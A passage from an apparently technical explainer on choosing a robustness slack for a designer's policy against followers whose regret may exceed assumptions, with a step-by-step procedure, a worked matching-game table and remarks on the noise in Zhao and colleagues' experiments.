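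### Choosing the slack from a measured curve

A designer can draw such a curve for a trained policy and use it to choose the slack:

1. Train policies with several slacks, starting from zero, and with several random seeds for each.
2. Let new agents with the assumed rewards learn to respond to each policy, and record its average payoff.
3. Choose one test for the worst case and apply it to every policy. It could be a set of plausible rewards, or newly trained adversaries with a fixed slack.
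4. Plot the two payoffs against each other, and include any simple policies that are available, such as the Saez formula. Discard every policy that another one beats on both.
5. Choose among the rest according to how likely the errors are, or how large a nominal loss is acceptable.
6. Test the chosen policy again with new seeds and with types of agent that played no part in the choice.

The worst-case test has to be the same for every policy. If the designer tested each policy only against the slack it was trained with, the policies trained with the most slack would get the hardest tests and look worse than they are.

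In the matching game, suppose the designer thinks that the follower's average regret may be as high as 0.1. Training with different slacks would ideally give these policies:

| Training slack | Probability of U | Payoff under the assumed rewards | Worst case at a test slack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.04 | 0.30 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 3.18 | 2.87 |
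| 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 2.83 |

The first small slack is well worth using, since it lowers performance under the assumed rewards by 0.10 and raises the guarantee by 0.90. Increasing the slack to 0.04 lowers performance by another 0.10 and raises the guarantee by 0.40. Increasing it again to 0.10 lowers performance by 0.12 and raises the guarantee by only 0.07. The designer can discard the last policy, because a slack of 0.10 is better in both columns.

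The best choice of slack depends on how likely the worst case is. Suppose the follower either has the assumed rewards or does the most harm that the test allows. Raising the slack from 0 to 0.01 is then worthwhile if the harmful case has a probability above 10 percent. Raising it further to 0.04 is worthwhile above 20 percent, and to 0.10 only above 63 percent. The slack that exactly covers the feared error gives the highest guarantee, but it's often not the best choice. For a designer who puts the probability of the harmful case at 25 percent, a slack of about 0.04 is better, even though the follower's regret may reach 0.1.

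In a large simulation, random variation between training runs can hide the shape of the curve. The nominal loss of 11 points in the tax experiment is only slightly larger than its standard error. To cut that error to 4 points, Zhao and colleagues would have needed about five times as many runs for each policy. In their matrix game, they reported only two slack values. The larger did about as well as the smaller with the assumed and mildly hostile agents, and better with the rest. They would have had to try slacks above 50 to find where protection starts to reduce performance with the assumed agents.
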